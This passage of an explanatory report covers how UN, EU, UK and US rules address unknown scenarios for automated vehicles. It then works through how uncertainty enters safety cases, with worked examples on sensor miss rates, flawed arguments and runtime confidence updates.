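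The UN rules come closest to covering runtime uncertainty with their fallback requirement, under which a vehicle that can't continue has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's version of a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British paper on why a vehicle might need to do this. The reasons include collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the operational design domain and a user who fails to take over. High uncertainty about the scene is not among the reasons named. A sofa on a dry motorway at noon would not count as leaving the domain, so a car that couldn't identify it might have no explicit trigger for a fallback, though it would still have to avoid hitting the sofa.

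Regulators are planning a second phase of work, to run until about 2029. Japan wants the rules to address end-to-end systems, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to find the cause of an accident. Britain has suggested requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The terms of reference call for performance-based, technology-neutral proposals. That would make it difficult to require a particular kind of uncertainty estimate, but the rules could still require cars to respond safely to unfamiliar objects.

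Another topic is which metrics manufacturers should monitor. The European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. When ranked by distance to the vehicle ahead, a random crash rated as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Such a metric could give early warning of a common kind of crash, but it would not have detected the danger when an empty car approached floodwater on a clear road.

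### The EU, the UK and the United States

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for the type-approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. An authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Under Annex II, the manufacturer defines acceptance criteria and uses them to evaluate the residual risk in the operational design domain. The annex, as adopted in 2022, gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

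This is the clearest number in any of these binding texts, but it is hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take 1,000 cars almost three and a half years of driving day and night. Manufacturers therefore have to combine road tests with simulation and other evidence when they apply for approval. The figure covers all causes of death together, so it limits the harm from unknown scenarios without requiring a separate estimate of it.

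The European Commission amended these rules again in 2026, changing several definitions, including the one for automated valet parking. Guidance from the JRC (2025), the Commission's research centre, covers the tests that approval authorities carry out and how to interpret the operational design domain. The EU will probably add the new UN regulation to its type-approval system, according to Inside Global Tech.

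The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains much less engineering detail. Section 1 requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. Section 2 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. It doesn't mention uncertainty estimates or unknown scenarios, so any such requirement would have to come from the principles or from regulations under the Act. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

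The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can act afterwards through investigations and recalls. On 26 June 2026, the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The agency has since begun work on a standard. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA intends to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that on 30 July the agency announced a three-year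 partnership with an SAE affiliate to gather data and develop the standard, with $5 million from the government.

A day later, NHTSA asked for comments on new voluntary guidance. The proposed topics include construction zones, emergency responders, remote assistance, safety cases and behaviour after a crash, but no separate chapter covers unknown scenarios or a car's uncertainty. The comment period runs until July 2027. The agency's next proposal, in autumn 2026, covered optional cyan lamps that would show when an automated system is driving, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*.

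The United States also voted for the global regulation in June, but the vote didn't create a US rule. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation, and a country that finds it can't must explain why in writing. If NHTSA chose to adopt it, the agency would have to reconcile a regulation built on safety cases with its own preference for objective tests.

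### Can a rule cover what nobody has listed?

Critics object that nobody can count unknown scenarios, so a rule about them can only prescribe a process. A manufacturer could hold all the required meetings and produce all the documents, but still fail to discover that its cars drive into floods. Similarly, Koopman and Widen complain that safety standards emphasise hazards already identified.

The new UN rules are open to this objection because they depend heavily on an authority's judgment of a safety case. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessments that matched no requirement. Two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. Under the 1958 treaty, approval in one country allows sale in the others without further checks, so manufacturers would have a reason to apply to the most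 lenient authority. The guidance document should reduce these differences, but regulators don't plan to adopt it until March 2027, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect.

Defenders of this approach reply that a fixed list of tests would be worse. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the safety case with a single performance metric. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomes the rules as technology-neutral and applicable to any use. A company can update its safety case when it finds a new hazard, but a regulator may need years to add a test.

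The Netherlands has proposed going further, with an AI management system that would regulate AI through a company's processes. It would not require special tests for AI or a new approval each time a developer updates a model. This would appeal to companies that release software every few weeks. But Waymo's school-bus problem began with an update, so a regulator that stopped requiring re-approval would need another way to find out quickly when an update had made a car worse.

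Engineers can't list unknown scenarios, but they can count the harm and near misses that result from them. They can also use the Good-Turing method to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. These figures apply only while the cars and roads stay much the same. Within that limit, a regulator can require a result as well as a process, as the EU does when it asks for acceptance criteria.

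Regulators can also help companies learn from each other's discoveries. The UN working group's priorities for 2027 include rules for exchanging information about relevant scenarios. If Zoox reported how smoke hid a fire scene, other developers could test their cars in smoke before encountering it on the road, and the scenario would no longer be unknown to them. Companies may be reluctant to share failures with competitors, so a voluntary exchange would probably miss some of the most useful cases.

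NHTSA's fixed tests could instead catch problems in familiar situations. Most of the 2025 and 2026 recalls involved such situations, and a good test of each might have found the problem before the public did. Manufacturers would train their cars for these tests, but that is less of a concern when cars often encounter the tested situation.

NHTSA could test how cars respond to unfamiliar objects by publishing the procedure but keeping the objects secret. It might place an object in the car's lane, chosen at random that day from a large collection, and require the car to stop or steer around it safely. If a car passed all 30 such trials, the agency could conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate for objects from that collection is below about 10%. The test would expose a car that often drives into things it can't identify, but not one that fails once in 1,000 times. It would also be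 hard to reconcile with Morrison's aim that manufacturers know with certainty whether they comply, because a car with a small failure rate could pass on one day and fail on another.

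## How does doubt enter the argument that a vehicle is safe?

If a car passed all 30 trials with secret objects, its developer would still have to explain in the safety case why the result applies to other objects and other streets. Any doubt about whether that explanation is right is assurance uncertainty, which can remain even after the car passes every test.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

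A safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until they reach claims that they can support directly with evidence. One branch might look like this:

1. The robotaxi is acceptably safe on the city's streets.
2. It avoids hitting pedestrians who step into the road, whenever it has room to stop.
3. Its perception system detects those pedestrians early enough.
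4. In a test with 10,000 pedestrians, it detected 99.85% of them early enough.

The last line is evidence and the others are claims. The branch also depends on assumptions, for example, that the pedestrians in the test resemble those in the city.

An established way to look for doubt in such an argument is to examine its context, evidence and inferences separately (Burton and Herd, 2023, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*). The context includes the specification, and an incomplete specification can leave a gap that no test reveals. For example, if the engineers who wrote the second claim thought only of people on foot, nothing in the branch covers someone lying in the road.

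The test data may not represent the conditions in which the car will drive. Suppose the perception system misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If only 1% of the pedestrians in the test appear at night, the measured miss rate is about 0.15%. But if 20% of the pedestrians in the city appear at night, the real rate is about 1.1%, roughly seven times as high. Repeating the test with 100 times as many pedestrians in the same proportions would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong figure.

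The inference from one claim to the next can also fail. Uber's car at Tempe detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and still hit her, so the third claim can be true when the second is false. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) cites a call for research connecting the performance of AI models with the safety of the whole system. It points out that ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, doesn't make this connection.

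### Why complexity leaves gaps

In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) attribute many of these doubts to complexity. They call a system complex if its parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could predict just from knowing the parts and how they interact. Waymo's school-bus fault at least came close to meeting this definition, because two sensible features began to conflict after a change to a third part of the software.

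Complexity creates what Burton and McDermid call a semantic gap, a difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. A driver told to take care near a school knows that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it. Engineers have to express "take care" as objects, distances and speeds, and they will probably leave something out. Burton and McDermid attribute the gap to unpredictable surroundings, to unpredictable behavior by the system itself, and to the transfer of decisions from people to software that doesn't understand the context as they do.

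The gap leads to specification uncertainty, or doubt about what safe behaviour would be in every situation. Engineers also face technical uncertainty, or doubt about how well the sensors and software will perform. Both contribute to assurance uncertainty. A safety argument that is sound at release can become unsound later because the roads, the software and the public's expectations of safety change.

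Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from operating in an open world, and even a car that followed only handwritten rules would meet situations its developers had not foreseen. Machine learning adds doubts about whether the training data cover enough situations, and its models are too complicated for engineers to inspect as they would ordinary software.

Burton and McDermid want regulators to consider how hard a task is to specify and check before they approve a system for it. For example, recognising traffic signs to warn a driver about speed is easier to assure than recognising pedestrians for a car that drives itself through a city. They acknowledge that there are no agreed criteria for measuring this difficulty, and expect any measure to be relative. They also limit their proposals to machine learning that performs specific tasks, because end-to-end systems raise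 further open questions. That limit was reasonable in 2023, but Tesla and others now use end-to-end systems.

Under a British proposal, a regulator would check the argument after release by comparing the crash rate on the road with a target. If only one manufacturer's crash rate exceeds the target, the regulator might suspect that company's safety case, but if every manufacturer's does, the shared rules about what counts as safe may be wrong. This is a useful first guess, though companies that buy the same sensor could also fail together.

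Burton has continued this work with Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), written for a 2026 symposium. They analyse the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments and identify extensions to conventional methods, but claim only that combining these extensions may help reduce the gaps. Burton and Herd had already concluded that developers must keep refining the argument after they deploy a system, as they discover new sources of doubt.

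### Preventing, removing, tolerating and forecasting uncertainty

Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, adapt a classification that engineers already use for faults. The two researchers, who work at the carmaking supplier Bosch, list four responses to uncertainty:

| Response | A driving example |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Restrict the car to motorways, where it should rarely meet pedestrians |
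| Removal | Study recordings of unidentified objects, discover motorised tricycles, and add them to the software |
| Tolerance | Give the car sensors with overlapping views, or a network that outputs its epistemic uncertainty |
| Forecasting | Estimate how many kinds of object remain unknown before deciding whether to release the car |

Some researchers recommend preventing uncertainty first, since engineers need no further measures against a problem they have avoided. But a car on public roads will always meet some surprises, so these researchers think it also needs to tolerate uncertainty.

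How well each response works depends on the type of uncertainty. Besides aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, Gansch and Adee distinguish ontological uncertainty, in which a model omits something relevant without its developers realising. Many researchers would count this as epistemic, because it comes from lack of knowledge, but Gansch and Adee separate it because it needs a different remedy. If a network has a category for tricycles but often misidentifies them, more measurements will show how often. If nobody thought to include tricycles, engineers first have to discover the omission.

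In a small example, 60% of the objects that a camera meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are things the developers have not allowed for. The classifier returns nothing for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians and for 70% of unknown objects. The share of empty results that come from unknown objects is therefore

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.045) ≈ 63%

Engineers looking for missing classes should start with those recordings. But the 10% is an assumption, and if it were 1%, the share would be only about 14%.

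Gansch and Adee think that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build only limited knowledge into a car. They expect more from removal during use. This is an important concession, since they classify networks that estimate their own uncertainty as a form of tolerance. They may concede too much, because Cruise's software was cautious about obstacles it had not identified. Removal during use also requires some car to meet each unforeseen situation first. Recordings of that encounter can protect later cars, but the first car still needs some form of tolerance.

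### From uncertainty to an estimate of risk

BMW's first Level 3 system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so it relies heavily on prevention. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how the system's developers argued that the remaining risk was acceptable. The developers required the system to cause fewer injuries than human driving, with a safety margin. The numbers in the paper's examples don't describe the real car.

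For brief hazards, they calculate

injury rate = rate of the hazard × P(wrong response) × P(collision) × P(injury)

where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. In one example, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. If the car fails to respond, it always hits the vehicle, and 10% of these collisions are fatal. To keep deaths from this hazard below one in a billion hours, the chance of a wrong response must be below

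10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one in 2 million. Testing the whole car directly would require about 2 million successful trials, which is impractical.

Werling and colleagues therefore estimate the reliability of separate components and combine the results. In another example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Uncertainty about whether a sensor will miss the next pedestrian is treated as aleatoric, but uncertainty about its long-run miss rate is epistemic, because 1,000 encounters are too few to determine that rate exactly.

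To include the epistemic part, they estimate each miss rate as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This formula starts from the assumption that every miss rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and averages over the rates that remain plausible after the test. It gives miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The chance that at least two independent sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about 1.1 in 100,000. This is more than five times the 0.2 in 100,000 given by the raw proportions of 0, 0.1% and 0.2%, which don't allow for limited data.

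Combining sensors in this way greatly reduces the testing required. Werling and colleagues calculate that testing the system as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. Even showing that the system meets the limit of one in 2 million would take only about 2,450 encounters if none of the three sensors missed anything.

These savings depend on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, something such as thick smoke makes at least two of them miss the pedestrian. The true failure rate would then be about ten times the estimate, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues reduce this risk by training the sensors' software on independent data and modeling known common causes. They acknowledge that the dependence between failures is hard to estimate when there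 are so few failures to study.

To estimate the risk from a full hazard, a simulation draws many random combinations of speed, position, sensor error and other factors, then averages the resulting injury risk. Engineers vary the inputs to find out which affect the result most. They can then improve a component that performs badly, or collect more data where the estimate is too uncertain. After release, the company compares the cars' performance with the model's predictions and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

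This is more informative than reporting epistemic uncertainty as a separate score, because it shows how much a lack of data affects the risk of injury. But the estimate doesn't include software bugs, which Werling and colleagues control through the development process because engineers have no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. The simulation also can't include a hazard that nobody has identified.

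### When the argument is flawed

Suppose a safety case claims one dangerous failure in a billion hours of driving. A reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the true rate is one in a million hours. The expected rate per hour is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

This is about 100 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the engineers improved the car until a sound argument would support one failure in a trillion hours, the expected rate would fall by less than 1%. Reducing the doubt about the argument would help far more:

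| Chance that the argument is flawed | Expected failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| 10% | 101 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 0% | 1 |

The reviewer would have to be 99.9% sure of the argument to expect a rate no more than twice the one claimed. The 10% in this example is the chance of a flaw that hides a rate 1,000 times higher than claimed. Some flaws matter less, since a car can be safe even when its safety case is badly written.

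Driving can't realistically confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because by the rule of three this would take 3 billion hours without a failure. But far less driving can expose a flaw that raises the rate to one in a million. With such a flaw, the chance of driving 5 million hours without a failure would be less than 1%, so 5 million failure-free hours would reduce the reviewer's doubt from 10% to under 0.1%. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving eight hours a day would take about seven months to drive that many hours.

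One dangerous failure in the first million hours would instead raise the 10% to about 98%. A company should therefore treat an early failure as evidence about its whole argument, even if engineers can fix the immediate cause. Nolte and colleagues say evidence against a development assumption must trigger a re-evaluation if it means the company has underestimated the risk. They think the company should be able to ground the fleet in severe cases until it has dealt with the problem.

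### What runtime estimates can add

The cars' own uncertainty estimates can help engineers discover the flaw before a dangerous failure. Suppose a safety case assumes that motorised tricycles are too rare in a city to matter. If the networks in many cars start to disagree in one district, and recordings show tricycles there, engineers can correct the assumption without waiting for a crash.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to update confidence in individual claims as cars drive. They divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to 1. After r observations that support a claim and s that count against it,

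belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty here means having too few observations, so it shrinks as they accumulate. Herd and colleagues give the example of a system that detected 2,334 construction cones in testing and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001. That uncertainty looks far too low if the test images were unrepresentative, so the researchers add some by hand.

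Herd and colleagues then run the detector in a simulator and check it in groups of ten frames. A frame is bad, and counts against the claim, if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. If these frames were just added to the earlier counts, three bad frames out of ten would lower belief in the claim only from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd and colleagues therefore apply a penalty that lowers belief as soon as a bad frame appears, and belief recovers slowly if later frames are good.

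This makes the method more useful as a warning. But the penalty is a design choice, so the resulting belief should not be read as the probability that the claim is true. The method also assumes that separate groups of frames are independent, although consecutive frames usually show nearly the same scene.

The simulator contains the position of every cone, so the software can count the ones that the detector misses, but a real car has no such list. On the road, a company would have to use something it can observe, such as how often the detector reports low confidence, which Herd and colleagues mention as a possible early indicator. The runtime confidence estimate would then become evidence in the safety case, and any flaws in it would weaken the case.

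The danger is greatest when the logs show nothing unusual. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an assumption is false, and the fleet drives for a month without an alarm. If a false assumption would trigger the alarm 90% of the time, the chance that the assumption is false falls to about 1%. If it would trigger the alarm only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%. Engineers who overestimated the alarm's reliability could dismiss most of the doubt without good reason. This could easily happen if all the networks had learned to label tricycles as cars.

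The safety case therefore needs a separate branch for the uncertainty estimate, with a claim about how many dangerous misreadings it catches, evidence for that claim, and the conditions in which the evidence applies. Herd and colleagues cite a proposal by Ratiu and colleagues to add monitors that check whether the safety indicators are adequate.

### Are confidence figures worth having?

The reviewer's 10% in the flawed-argument example did not come from data. Similarly, Burton and Herd write that methods for calculating confidence in a whole safety case are "themselves subject to uncertainty and subjective judgement", because they need reliable confidence values for each part of the argument.

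Combining the values can add uncertainty, because the result depends on how the claims are related. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the claims can only be false all together, because of a shared flaw, the chance is 95%. If no two can be false at the same time, it is 50%. The reviewer may know little about how the claims are related, and a single figure such as 60% would hide this range.

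Engineers can instead assess confidence in words. Burton and Herd describe a method in which engineers write a separate argument setting out the grounds for trusting each part of the safety case, the remaining doubts, and why those doubts are too small to cause concern. This encourages engineers to look for specific weaknesses, which is probably more useful than debating whether their confidence is 94% or 96%. However, someone still has to decide what "too small" means. In the flawed-argument example, doubts of 1% and 0.1% would both sound small in words, but the expected failure rate is more than five times as high with 1% doubt.

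A rough number is therefore useful for testing a decision. A company that plans to put 3,000 cars on the road could repeat the calculation with a 1%, 10% and 30% chance of a flaw. If the company would go ahead only at 1%, and nobody can justify using 1% rather than 10%, it should start with fewer cars or collect more evidence.

Numbers based on counts should carry more weight than numbers based on opinion, and a safety case should keep the two clearly separate. The sensor estimate of 1.1 in 100,000 came from 1,000 recorded encounters and a stated assumption of independence, both of which other engineers can check. If the company merged it with a reviewer's estimate of 10% into one probability, those engineers could no longer see how much each number contributed to the result.
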